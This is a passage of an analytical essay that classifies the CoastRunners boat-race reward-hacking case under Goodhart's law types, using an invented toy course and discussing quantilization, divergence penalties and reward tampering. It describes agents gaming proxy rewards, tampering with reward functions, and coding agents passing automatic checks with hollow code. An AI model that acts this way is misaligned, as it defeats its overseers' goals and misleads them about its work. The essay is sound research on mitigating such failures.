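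*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses reward misspecification and Goodhart's law under one heading but separates them by timing. A reward is misspecified if it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective, which one could check before training. Goodhart's law takes effect during training. At first a high proxy reward goes with real quality, but later the model reaches unfamiliar outputs where that connection fails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* likewise predicts that the true objective will improve for a while before it gets worse. The toy course's reward is misspecified because it ranks a full loop above a perfect race. Only the unpublished learning curve could show whether the real boat ever got better at racing before it learned to loop in the lagoon.

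*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, uses a broader classification, counting any mistaken belief about how an intervention affects the goal as a possible source of Goodhart failure. Mateusz distinguishes a learning failure, where the belief was wrong from the start, from a transfer failure, where it was right at first and then stopped applying. If score never correlated with finishing among human players, OpenAI's assumption was a learning failure. If it did, the assumption was right about people but failed to transfer to the agent. Mateusz would count both as Goodhart failures, while the 1975 wording covers only the second.

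The narrower use is worth keeping, because once the label covers learning failures, "Goodhart's law" adds little about the boat to "misspecified reward".

### Regressional Goodhart

If score and finishing did go together among people, the next step is to ask how the relationship failed. Regressional Goodhart can be ruled out first. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

M = G + noise,

where M is the measure, G is the goal, and the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A high M can come from a high G, from lucky noise, or from both, so whoever picks the highest M will usually get some of both. Suppose that G is also normal, independent of the noise and equally variable. A boat whose score is 6 points above average then has an expected G only 3 points above average, and the other 3 points are noise. Measured by M alone, the boat looks better than it is.

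It is still the best choice, because a boat 8 points above average has an expected G 4 points above average, which is better than 3. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant also concludes that when this is the only problem, one should keep choosing the option with the largest proxy value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with normal noise, the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets harsher, and never turns negative.

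In the lagoon, higher scores go with worse racing. On the toy course, a boat with 20 points finishes and a boat with 24 does not, and the correlation across the five highest-scoring runs is −0.71. The error is also systematic. Luck would largely cancel out over many runs, yet OpenAI reported that the agent outscored human players on average. The extra points come from three targets in a known place, so any policy that circles them collects the points again on the next run. A better estimate of the agent's average score would only have confirmed that looping earns more points.

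Allowing for huge errors doesn't make CoastRunners a regressional case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the discrepancy between measure and goal has a much thicker tail than the goal itself, so that huge errors are not so rare, measure and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. The lagoon might count as one such error, but their result assumes that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and in CoastRunners it can't be. The boat has to stay off the course to collect points in the lagoon, so a boat that collects enough of them to outscore the racers has given up the race.

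Whether regressional Goodhart belongs under Goodhart's law is also disputed. In a forum discussion of Garrabrant's scheme, one objector pointed out that this kind of measure was imperfect before anyone used it and gets no worse at the top of the range. Taller basketball players remain better on average, however hard a team selects for height. Selecting only tall players usually lowers the correlation coefficient, but it doesn't change the underlying relationship between height and ability. The objection looks right by the three conditions above, because that relationship has not broken down. Manheim and Garrabrant disagree and call this the most fundamental type, since it affects every inexact measure. The dispute doesn't matter for the boat, because the regressional model does not fit the loop.

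Manheim and Garrabrant consider a case closer to the lagoon, in which a measure M depends on G and also on a cause X that the person using the measure has overlooked. They class the result as a worse case of regressional Goodhart if X is distributed like the error that person already expected, and as extremal Goodhart if it is distributed differently. Points from repeated circuits of the lagoon are an overlooked cause of the second kind, because they are close to zero for people racing normally but make up nearly the whole score for the trained agent.

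## The case for extremal Goodhart

If high scores went with finishing the race when people played CoastRunners, the lagoon loop is outside the range of play where that held, and extremal Goodhart covers this sort of failure. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* defines it this way: situations in which the proxy is extremely high may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people saw it track the goal. Its example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height generally helps at basketball, but Wadlow's came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

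Garrabrant also gives a geometric example, in which someone draws random points whose proxy and goal values are correlated, discards any that fall outside a large disc around the average, and keeps the point with the highest proxy value. If the correlation is 0.8 and the disc has a radius of 5 standard deviations (invented figures), the winner of a few draws might have a proxy value of 2 and an expected goal value of about 1.6. With a great many draws, the winner is closer to the edge of the disc. At a proxy value of 4, the expected goal value based on the correlation alone would be 3.2, but no point in the disc has a goal value above 3. At the maximum proxy value of 5, the goal value can only be 0, which is the average.

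A proxy can correlate strongly with the goal in ordinary cases and still fail under optimization, because the extreme cases may be too rare to affect the correlation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* describes a language model that gives one of three answers, two of them 49 percent of the time each and the third 2 percent of the time. The rare answer is the least acceptable (0.4, against 0.9 and 0.6) but earns the highest reward (0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48). Before training, the correlation between reward and acceptability works out to 0.88, but hard optimization still selects the rare answer.

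### Model insufficiency and change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes. In model insufficiency, one relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but people have worked with a simplified version that is accurate only over the range they have seen. A straight line may fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch and miss it badly further along. In a change of regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some boundary. Their simple model, with G for the goal and M for the measure, is:

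G = M + x, where M ≤ a

G = M + y, where M > a

The boundary is a, and x and y are the offsets on either side of it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was designed for, so a given reading goes with more damage than it used to.

The formula, taken literally, doesn't fit the boat, because G keeps rising with M past the boundary. If y is 10 below x, an optimizer that pushes M more than 10 past the boundary gets a higher G than it had at the boundary, whereas no amount of looping makes up for losing the race. But Manheim and Garrabrant offer the formula only as a simple model, and write more broadly that the relationship in the new region may be "fundamentally different".

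Some later writers define extremal Goodhart by its outcome. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which applies the four types to coding agents, calls a failure extremal if optimizing the proxy past a threshold makes the true outcome worse. It gives this label to 2,243 recorded runs in which agents passed an automatic check with hollow code.

### The classification that names the boat race

A classification published in 2019 assigns the boat race to extremal Goodhart "due to regime change". It combines the four Goodhart types with an existing scheme for sorting safety problems, which distinguishes several versions of an agent's objective. With two levels that the classification adds (model and implementation), these are:

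- Ideal specification: a perfect description of what the designers want.
- Model specification: the best approximation to it within a chosen formalism, such as the best reward function that anyone could write for the game.
- Design specification: the objective that the designers actually state.
- Implementation specification: what the computer runs, including the code of the agent and its environment.
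- Revealed specification: the objective that an observer would infer from the agent's behaviour.

Failures can occur in each gap between neighbouring levels. In this classification, the gap between ideal and model corresponds to regressional Goodhart, and the gap between model and design to extremal Goodhart. Tampering, such as an agent overwriting its own reward, falls between design and implementation and is classed as causal Goodhart. Robustness problems such as unsafe exploration fall in the last gap.

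In the boat race, following the track is only a local maximum of the reward, although the designers expect the proxy to be highest there because the true goal is. Small departures from the track lower the score, but the agent finds the global maximum, which is to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. The classification describes this as extending the reward beyond the domain it was designed for, into a region where it no longer correlates with the goal.

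It contrasts the boat with an agent that breaks a vase on its way to a goal because breaking it doesn't affect the reward. In the vase example, the intended behaviour does earn the maximum reward, but so do many other behaviours. The classification calls this model insufficiency.

Its two authors were unsure about parts of their mapping. They doubted that the model specification divides regressional from extremal Goodhart, because a poor choice of formalism could cause systematic errors of the extremal kind. They also couldn't place adversarial Goodhart, because an adversary can exploit a difference at any level. One of them still endorsed the mapping later but was disappointed that it had drawn so little discussion.

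The doubt about the dividing line affects how the boat is classified. Universe presumably got the reward by reading a number off the screen. If the formalism includes any function of the boat's position, OpenAI could have rewarded progress, and the fault lies between model and design. If it includes only numbers that the game displays, the score may have been the best proxy available. The fault would then lie between ideal and model, and the mapping would make the boat a regressional case, even though its extra points were systematic rather than noise. The score's behavior supports the extremal label better than the boat's place among the levels does.

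The local and global maxima also depend only on the reward and the game, and would exist even if high scorers had never tended to win. Calling the case extremal Goodhart further requires that score and goal correlate under normal circumstances. The classification includes this premise but no data to support it.

### Finding the boundary on the toy course

On the invented toy course, a perfect race takes 100 seconds and earns 20 points, while looping for the same time earns 24. In the six ordinary runs, every boat with at least 16 points finished. But no boat can finish with more than 20, because finishing takes the whole run and there are only 20 targets on the way. Any higher score requires some looping. The boundary a in the regime-change formula is therefore 20.

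If OpenAI is right that the loop scored more than any normal completion, the real boat was beyond a boundary of the same kind, because no run that scores more than the best normal finish can be a normal finish. OpenAI's claim therefore supports half of the extremal label as well as the charge of misspecification. It leaves open the other half, that higher scores went with better racing below the boundary.

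If runs lasted 200 seconds, a boat could loop first and still finish with up to 44 points, so only scores above 44 would rule out finishing. But a boat that arrived 100 seconds late would already have failed to finish quickly.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, divide the race in much the same way. They take the true reward to be something like the boat's final position or its time, and the observed reward to be the score. In their diagram, the two rewards agree on most routes, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. The diagram illustrates their model of the race and isn't based on measurements of ordinary routes.

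Whether following the track is a local maximum depends on what counts as a small change. A racer who misses one target loses a point, as the classification would lead us to expect. But a boat that races for 75 seconds and then loops scores 21, and the score keeps rising the earlier the boat leaves the course. This happens because the toy course ignores the trip to the lagoon. If the trip takes 5 seconds, a boat that leaves after t seconds scores

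0.2t + 0.24(95 − t) = 22.8 − 0.04t

as long as it reaches the lagoon before time runs out. This is more than 20 only if it leaves within the first 70 seconds. Leaving shortly before the end now costs points, so following the track is a local maximum after all. OpenAI described the real lagoon as isolated, which makes some cost of this kind likely. An agent that had already learned to race well, and improved only by small changes, could have had trouble getting from there to the loop.

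### Whether the loop is extreme

A lead of 20 percent over the average human player could be extreme if very few players came near it. Wadlow, Garrabrant's own example, was only about 27 percent taller than a seven-foot basketball player, but hardly anybody comes near his height. OpenAI didn't report how widely human scores varied in the boat game. The agent's lead was enormous if most players were within 5 percent of the average, but if scores commonly varied by 30 percent, some players may have beaten it.

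The better reply is that crossing a boundary changes the regime, however narrow the margin. On the toy course, the boat's 21 points are only 5 percent more than a perfect race earns, and it still doesn't finish. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) follows Laidlaw and colleagues in counting a policy trained on a correlated proxy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a reference policy, regardless of the size of its lead on the proxy. If human play is the reference, a boat that never finishes would qualify by any reasonable measure of racing.

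A harder problem for the label is that a looping boat need not score highly. On the toy course, a clumsy looping boat can score 18 points, the same as a boat that races, misses two targets and finishes, so no score threshold can separate the two. The break is between boats on the course and boats in the lagoon. The formula is right that every run above 20 points includes looping, but some looping runs score less.

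The definitions allow this. *Goodhart Taxonomy* mentions very high proxy values as only one simple place where a pattern can break, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe regions of the system's possible states before they simplify this to a threshold on M. They require that selecting for the proxy push the system into the bad region, which happens on the toy course because the highest scores are all in the lagoon. Someone who collected many recorded runs and kept the highest-scoring one would also end up with a loop. If the targets reappeared too slowly for looping to outscore racing, selecting for score would favour racing. A boat that looped anyway would be badly trained, and extremal Goodhart would be the wrong explanation.

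The choice of subtype is less certain than the choice of type. We can split the score into points for first-time hits on targets and points for repeat hits. A perfect race on the toy course earns 20 points from first-time hits and 0 from repeat hits, while a full loop earns 3 and 21. First-time hits measure progress in both cases, and repeat hits are the overlooked cause of a high score. An overlooked cause suggests model insufficiency, but Manheim and Garrabrant call it a change of regime if it contains a nonlinearity. Repeat hits do, because their points stay at zero until the boat turns back. The 2019 classification therefore seems right about the subtype, though little depends on it.

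### A borrowed score and an unknown training history

In both subtypes, somebody learns a relationship in one region and then relies on it in another. OpenAI took the score from the game's makers and never fitted it to any region.

The best reply is that the game's makers did the fitting, if only informally. Laidlaw and colleagues think reward designers usually have a range of behaviour in mind. If the makers did too, they presumably imagined people trying to win a race. OpenAI then used their score on an agent that had no habit of trying to win. On this view, the extremal label requires a range of behaviour in which the score worked, no matter who found it.

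That reading of the definition seems right, but the argument relies on a guess about the game's makers. They may have added the targets as a challenge separate from winning the race. In that case, high scorers might not have tended to win in any group of players.

A further objection is that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reserves the word "Goodharting" for cases in which the true objective first rises and then falls during training. The paper found such a drop in 19.3 percent of experiments across a range of simple environments with randomly drawn rewards, so training on a flawed reward often doesn't produce this pattern.

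Without a learning curve, we can't say whether the boat meets this narrower definition. If it went to the lagoon without first learning to race, it doesn't meet the definition. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* develops early stopping of training as a remedy, but that would not have helped in that case.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition compares regions, so the order of events doesn't matter. A boat that went straight to the lagoon would still have ended up where the relationship between score and finishing the race, as seen in human players, no longer held.

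### Quantilization

The extremal label suggests that the remedy is to pursue the proxy less hard and stay where it is known to work. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends quantilization for this, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her paper on the method as an error-tolerant framework for software agents.

A quantilizer takes options from a trusted source, such as human play, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that q = 1 gives plain imitation, and that as q approaches zero the quantilizer picks the highest-scoring option the source ever produces. OpenAI's suggestion of learning from demonstrations is therefore the same remedy with q = 1.

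If the trusted source picks an option with probability D, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D/q. With q = 0.1, a bad option is at most ten times as likely as under the source. *Embedded Agency* states the guarantee in terms of error: if the proxy is wrong by at most c on average over the source's options, it overestimates the goal by at most c/q on average over the quantilizer's choices.

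On the toy course, the six ordinary runs can serve as the trusted source. Three of them finish, with 20, 18 and 16 points, and the other three score less. A quantilizer that keeps the top half always finishes, whereas an imitator finishes half the time. Whatever fraction q it keeps, the quantilizer never goes to the lagoon, because none of the six runs went there.

But human players might occasionally loop. Suppose 2 percent of human runs are full loops and the rest are split equally among the six ordinary runs.

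| Share of human runs kept (q) | Average score | Finishes | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (plain imitation) | 15.2 | 49% | 2% |
| Top half | 18.3 | 96% | 4% |
| Top tenth | 20.8 | 80% | 20% |
| Top fiftieth | 24 | 0% | 100% |

The loops have the highest scores, so the quantilizer always keeps them, and the probability of a loop is 2 percent divided by q. As q falls, the average score keeps rising, but the share of finishers rises and then collapses. Someone who tuned q by score alone would keep lowering it until every run was a loop. *Embedded Agency* warns of this and asks where a trusted source would come from.

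For CoastRunners, the obvious source is human play, and a poor substitute would ruin the method. Suppose we add 90 low-scoring runs, in which the boat is steered at random, to the six ordinary and four looping runs. The top tenth is then the original ten runs, only three of which finish, and the top 4 percent all loop for part or all of the time.

Everitt and colleagues applied quantilization to the boat race in 2017. They reasoned that the loop scored only about 20 percent more than a winning strategy, so an agent could give up about 20 percent of its reward and choose at random from a large range of winning policies. But the 20 percent figure comes from OpenAI, which compared the agent with the average human player, who may not have won. Even if the loop did score 20 percent more than a winning strategy, the agent would give up only a sixth of its reward, as it would by dropping from 24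 to 20 points on the toy course.

Winning policies also may not outnumber looping ones at that level. Of the six ordinary and four looping runs, five score at least 20, and only one of those five finishes. Everitt and colleagues themselves warn that many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same bad state, in which case sampling among them would only produce different ways of exploiting it.

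They therefore describe a more elaborate agent, which favours policies that draw their reward from many states. Suppose the toy race repeats endlessly and the agent considers only racing and looping. Racing collects reward from 20 targets and looping from 3, so the agent would choose to race with probability 20/23, or about 87 percent. This agent exists only in theory, since it would first have to estimate the value of every possible policy.

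Experiments with a simpler version show that quantilizing agents do much better when there are more good alternatives. In a small grid, one tile gave a false reward of 1, and one, two or four other tiles gave a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the false tile. The quantilizing agents received an average true reward of 0.67 to 0.77 with four good tiles, depending on how high their target reward was set, but only 0.05 to 0.38 with one.

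Carey tested quantilization with human demonstrations on three tasks. The task most like the CoastRunners lagoon is Video Pinball, in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score by nudging the table to keep it there. The true reward was the score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent in the trap. In all three tasks, quantilizers earned more true reward than an agent trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, one quantilizer did much better in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, although Carey's abstract reports that quantilizers outperformed the baselines.

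Models that control robots can draw N candidate actions, predict how well each will turn out, and take the best. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as N grows, this method increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high. With N set at 75, the paper also tested a weaker relative of quantilization that spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates.

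If we drew 75 runs from the human players in the table and picked the one with the highest score, it would be a loop 78 percent of the time. On average, the 75 runs would include one or two loops and about a dozen perfect races, so spreading the choice over several high-scoring runs could help a good deal. This would not help with an agent that already loops in every run.

### Staying close to human play

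Instead of sampling from human runs, OpenAI could have trained the agent on the score minus a penalty for straying from human play. Developers of language models commonly use a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of difference, between the actions chosen by the trained model and a base model. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend using the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the states that the trained and base policies visit instead.

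Comparing states makes sense for the boat. One unusual turn may be enough to take it into the lagoon, and much of its steering there might resemble ordinary cornering. Its position shows that its behavior is unusual, because people trying to win would hardly spend a whole race in the lagoon.

The choice of divergence matters too. Suppose that every run on the toy course is either a perfect race or a full loop, that human players loop in 2 percent of runs, and that we subtract one point for each unit of divergence. If the agent loops in a fraction p of its runs, its average score is 20 + 4p and the χ² penalty is

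(p − 0.02)² / (0.02 × 0.98)

The agent does best by looping in about 6 percent of its runs. With a KL divergence penalty of the same weight, it does best by looping in about 53 percent. If human players never loop, any looping makes both penalties infinite, so the agent races.

Quantilization and these penalties would keep the boat out of the lagoon, given good data on human play and sensible settings. But they improve on imitation only if higher-scoring players are also better racers. In the group where three players cut corners to finish and the other three outscore them but run out of time, a quantilizer that keeps the top half would imitate only the three who ran out of time. It would avoid the lagoon but never finish a race, whereas an agent that imitated all six players would finish half its races.

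## The case for causal Goodhart

If high scorers in CoastRunners did tend to race better, it was probably because getting round the course leads to both results. A boat that makes progress passes targets along the way and eventually finishes, but the points themselves don't help it finish. Causal Goodhart covers failures in relationships of this kind. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the proxy and the goal are correlated because the goal causes the proxy or a third thing causes both, and someone then raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Its example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height is correlated with basketball skill, and takes up basketball.

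Manheim and Garrabrant put more weight on intervention, which can change a relationship people had understood correctly. Someone may use a good model of wind speeds to place windmills, then build so many that the windmills slow the wind and make the model wrong.

### The causal graph of the race

A causal graph joins variables with arrows that run from cause to effect. In the boat race, progress round the course has arrows to finishing and to target hits, and target hits have an arrow to score. Circling in the lagoon also has an arrow to target hits, but none to progress or finishing. The agent's steering determines how much the boat progresses and how much it circles, and because each run has limited time, more time spent on one leaves less for the other.

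On the toy course, let p be the percentage of the course that a boat covers and c the number of seconds it spends circling. A good boat covers one percent per second, so p + c cannot exceed 100. Then

score = 0.2p + 0.24c − targets missed

and the boat finishes only if p = 100. People who race leave c at zero, so apart from missed targets their scores measure progress. The agent can vary both. Each second that it moves from racing to circling costs one percent of the course and gains 0.04 points.

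The graph gives a reason to expect the correlation that OpenAI never measured, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, among the invented players who cut corners to finish, missed targets lowered scores more than progress raised them.

In the simplest causal failures, the proxy rises and the goal stays where it was. Looping in the lagoon does more harm than that because the boat spends the race there instead of finishing. If runs lasted 200 seconds, a boat could loop first and still finish. For someone who cared only about crossing the line, that would be a textbook causal case, because looping would add up to 24 points without affecting the goal.

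### Whether scoring helps a boat to win

The claim that score and winning share a cause is easily mistaken for the claim that scoring helps a boat to win, at least up to a point. The difference is in what would happen if someone gave a racing boat a few extra hits. The boat would finish sooner if each hit speeds it up, but at the same time as before if progress is the only link between score and winning.

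The second claim is therefore true only if the game has a rule that connects targets with speed. OpenAI mentioned no such rule in 2016. The best evidence for one is Amodei's later remark that targets give the boat turbo. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a version of the 2022 paper on unhackable proxies, describes the boat as collecting "powerups", but it cites the 2016 post, which doesn't use the word. According to the JoriGames instructions, jumps can give players an advantage and tight turns can slow them down, but the instructions include nothing about a boost from targets.

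A bonus for finishing would create a causal link in the other direction, from winning to score. But Amodei recalls that targets were the only source of points, which rules out such a bonus.

Suppose turbo did exist. In an example with invented figures, a boat that hits nothing takes 120 seconds to finish, and each of 20 hits saves one second, but three of the targets are so far off the racing line that reaching them adds two seconds each. A boat that takes the 17 easy targets finishes in 103 seconds, and a boat that takes all 20 finishes in 106. Scoring therefore shortens the finishing time up to 17 points and lengthens it after that, even among boats that never go near the lagoon.

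If hitting targets gave the boat turbo, the case for the causal label would be weaker, because *Goodhart Taxonomy* reserves that label for correlations that don't come from the proxy causing the goal. Hits could then directly help a boat win, much as height helps a basketball player. But the hits in the lagoon still wouldn't help, because the boat would use the extra speed to circle the lagoon. Any help would also come from the hits rather than the score, since adding points by hand would not make a boat faster.

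### Which variable the boat acts on

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes according to where the intervention occurs. This can differ from where the correlation originates, as it does in the boat race.

In a shared cause intervention, someone maximizes a common cause of the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine students who take two correlated tests. A teacher who trains general test-taking skill acts on a cause of both results, which is likely to lower the correlation between them. The shared cause in CoastRunners is progress, and maximizing it means racing perfectly. Every boat would then finish, and scores would differ only because some boats had missed targets. The CoastRunners boat did the opposite of maximizing progress.

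An intermediary intervention sets a variable on the causal chain from the goal to the proxy. This subtype fits best if we let progress stand for the goal, because target hits then lie between progress and score, and the boat raised them by circling. It doesn't fit if the goal is finishing, because a boat hits the targets before it crosses the line, so finishing can't cause the hits.

Metric manipulation means setting the proxy directly and leaving everything else alone, as when a teacher changes the grades. The boat hit real targets and the game awarded points under its own rules, so the boat did not set its score directly. Its behavior fits the definition better if we treat hits and score as a single variable. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term about as loosely when they describe the cobra effect, where they count raising an overlooked cause of the metric as manipulation.

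The six ordinary runs on the toy course, half of which finish, show how much the choice of variable matters.

| What someone does | Boats that finish |
|---|---|
| Picks out the boats that scored at least 16 | 100% |
| Makes every boat race perfectly | 100% |
| Overwrites every boat's score with 18 | 50% |
| Makes every boat circle clumsily for 18 points | 0% |

Overwriting the scores is pure metric manipulation. It makes the score useless but doesn't change how the boats race, so half of them still finish. Circling also makes the score useless, but it makes the racing worse as well.

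### Finding high scores and producing them

Garrabrant's taxonomy includes a test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three types. The failure is causal if it goes away when one samples a case that already has a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise the value. For example, someone who looks for good basketball players will find tall people, but practising basketball makes nobody taller.

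If we sample only from the six ordinary runs, the boat race qualifies as a causal case, because the three highest-scoring runs all finish. It no longer qualifies if we add the four runs that go to the lagoon, because the four highest-scoring runs of the ten all fail to finish.

The second verdict doesn't depend on how common the loops are, because every run above 20 points includes looping. If OpenAI's comparison with normal runs is right, the failure will appear in any collection of real runs that includes scores as high as the agent's, without anyone intervening.

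*Goodhart Taxonomy* doesn't specify where the samples should come from, but human runs alone are a poor choice, because an extremal failure would also disappear if we looked only at ordinary cases. A sample of ten people probably wouldn't include anyone like Robert Wadlow, so it would make height look like a reliable guide to basketball ability. To distinguish the causal type from the extremal type, we need a sample that includes extreme cases.

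The human sample is more informative if we compare runs with the same score. The one ordinary run with 18 points misses two targets and finishes, while a clumsy boat that circles for 18 points doesn't finish. At that score, sampling from ordinary play removes the failure, and 18 points is hardly extreme, so this is the strongest example for the causal label. But it requires a much clumsier boat than OpenAI's, whose score no ordinary run could have matched.

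The test would also be unreliable if a small share of human runs were full loops. At 2 percent, for example, the best of 35 runs would be a loop about half the time, so testing a few dozen players could give either result by chance.

Nobody seems to have run such a test on CoastRunners, but an experiment with language models comes close. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores "gold". They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate it. They then optimized against the imitations using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the language model unchanged.

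Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and declines from there. Since best-of-n only samples, this decline can't be causal by Garrabrant's test, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

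Gao and colleagues give a causal example. Informative answers tend to be long, so long answers may tend to be good. Optimizing against a reward model that has learned to favour length will then produce longer answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, this is causal only if something makes the answers longer without making them more informative. Picking the longest answers from an unchanged model should still select more informative ones. Gao and colleagues describe the causal type as a generalization of the regressional one and expect the two to look alike in their experiments, so they distinguish the two types differently from Garrabrant.

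### Whether training selects or intervenes

How Manheim and Garrabrant would classify the boat also depends on the distinction between sampling and producing. They call whoever is pursuing the goal the regulator. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only that the regulator select among possible states according to the proxy, while causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene. They explicitly rule out a causal effect if the regulator only selects and has overlooked a cause of the metric, such as repeat hits in the lagoon.

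The regulator was OpenAI, which chose the score and trained on it but never steered the boat. *Goodhart Taxonomy* says that causal Goodhart doesn't arise in a closely parallel problem, choosing between algorithms by their performance on some test inputs. The choice doesn't affect how an algorithm performs. Similarly, a policy of looping would have earned the same score and missed the finish whether or not training found it.

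For language models, one common form of training amounts to selection quite literally. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives the result of training with a penalty for straying from the original model:

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/λ)

Here π₀(z) is the probability that the original model gives answer z, r(z) is the reward for that answer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Training only changes how often the model gives answers that it could already give. By the same formula, if human players loop in 2 percent of their runs on the toy course, an agent trained with a KL penalty of weight 1 loops in 53 percent. A loop earns four points more than a perfect race, so training multiplies the odds of a loop by e⁴, or about 55. Training could not produce a loop that had zero probability under the original policy.

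Recent work on reward hacking often ignores the difference between selecting and intervening. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a model's weights and the procedure that selects its outputs as alternative ways of building the same policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) both represent optimization as keeping only the cases where the proxy exceeds some threshold, then raising the threshold. This approach can't represent a failure that arises only when someone intervenes, but it can represent the lagoon loop, because a threshold of 20 points on the toy course excludes every boat that finishes.

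Still, the loop existed only because something steered a boat into the lagoon and kept it there. OpenAI didn't find it by searching through old recordings. Demski's *Selection vs Control* argues that people use "optimization" for two different things, though it doesn't claim a precise formal definition of either. Roughly, selection compares candidates and keeps the best, while control steers a single process as it unfolds. Reinforcement learning involves both. Training compares the results of many runs and can always start another, but within a run the policy controls one boat.

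The failure looks extremal if we describe OpenAI's choice of a policy, and causal if we describe what that policy did during a race. But the agent was not trying to finish the race, and it made no mistake about causes, since circling does raise the score. If anyone confused correlation with causation, it was OpenAI, which expected that raising the score would get the boat round the course. Manheim and Garrabrant classify cases where an agent acts on someone else's incentive as adversarial Goodhart instead.

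When Garrabrant published the taxonomy in 2017, a year after OpenAI's post, Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of the causal type. Garrabrant thought that most AI didn't act in environments where the problem would arise, and that where it did, the error was easy to avoid. This is weak evidence about the boat, which the taxonomy doesn't discuss, but it suggests that Garrabrant didn't see reinforcement learning on a bad reward as an obvious causal failure.

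### Tampering with the reward

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, published the classification that assigns the boat race to extremal Goodhart. They keep the causal type for tampering, which they draw as

U* → U ← W

where U* is the true objective, U is the proxy, and W is something else that affects the proxy. W might be the parameters of the reward function, the human feedback that an agent learns from, or the status of its off switch. In their example, an environment called Rocks & Diamonds, the true objective is the number of diamonds that the agent delivers to a goal area. An agent that changes the reward function so that it also rewards rocks will get more reward without delivering any more diamonds.

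Circling could take the place of W in this diagram, because it raises the score by a route that doesn't go through progress. So the diagram alone doesn't rule out the causal type for the boat. Krakovna and Kumar rule it out because in their mapping, tampering exploits a gap between the stated objective and the program that runs. OpenAI meant to reward the score, and as far as anyone knows, its program rewarded the score.

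The boat would have been tampering with its reward if, for example, it had parked where the background made the screen-reading network output a higher score. A better network would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop the boat from looping to knock over real targets. Tampering deserves its own category in practice because the two problems need different fixes. But the loop can still be causal Goodhart as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, because their definition doesn't require the agent to interfere with the reward mechanism.

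Krakovna and Kumar also connect their mapping to selection and control. They think that selection produces the stated objective, that control produces the agent's behaviour, and that the causal type is more relevant to control. They don't call the boat's loop causal, even though it was behaviour, because they trace it back to the stated objective. The agent did pursue what OpenAI had told it to pursue.

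### Causal accounts from 2025 and 2026

Recent causal work on proxies is mostly about reward models, which learn from examples what people prefer. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such a model learns which features go with a high rating, when what it needs is the effect of a response on what people really want. It draws this graph:

D → X → Ŷ ← U → Y

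In the graph, D is the response, X its surface features (such as length or a confident tone), Ŷ the estimated preference, U the unobserved aspects of preference and Y the true preference. For the boat, D would be steering, X target hits, Ŷ the score and Y finishing. The graph has no path of arrows from D to Y, so taken literally it implies that nothing the model writes could affect the true preference and no steering could get a boat to the finish. A graph of the race needs the extra path from steering through progress to finishing.

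The paper's remedy is instrumental variables, a statistical method for estimating causal effects when an experiment is impractical. OpenAI did not need this method because it could run as many boats as it liked and observe what they did.

In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi conclude that a model that learns without knowing the causal structure behind its data ends up misaligned with the true goal. They distinguish three structures: the familiar confounder (a factor that influences both goal and proxy), "mirror confounding" and cascading. Progress in the boat race is a confounder of the first kind. But the makers of CoastRunners wrote the scoring rule themselves, so there was no learning step in which a model could have mistaken a correlation for a cause.

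*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at a 2026 machine learning conference, proposes testing whether improvements in the proxy keep matching improvements in the goal, instead of testing for correlation. The model for this is James Watt's governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. On the toy course, a boat that learns to cover more of the course gains points and gets closer to finishing. The improvements stop matching when the boat starts to gain points by leaving for the lagoon. This approach avoids the argument over which runs to count, but applying it to the real boat would require the learning curve, which OpenAI never published.

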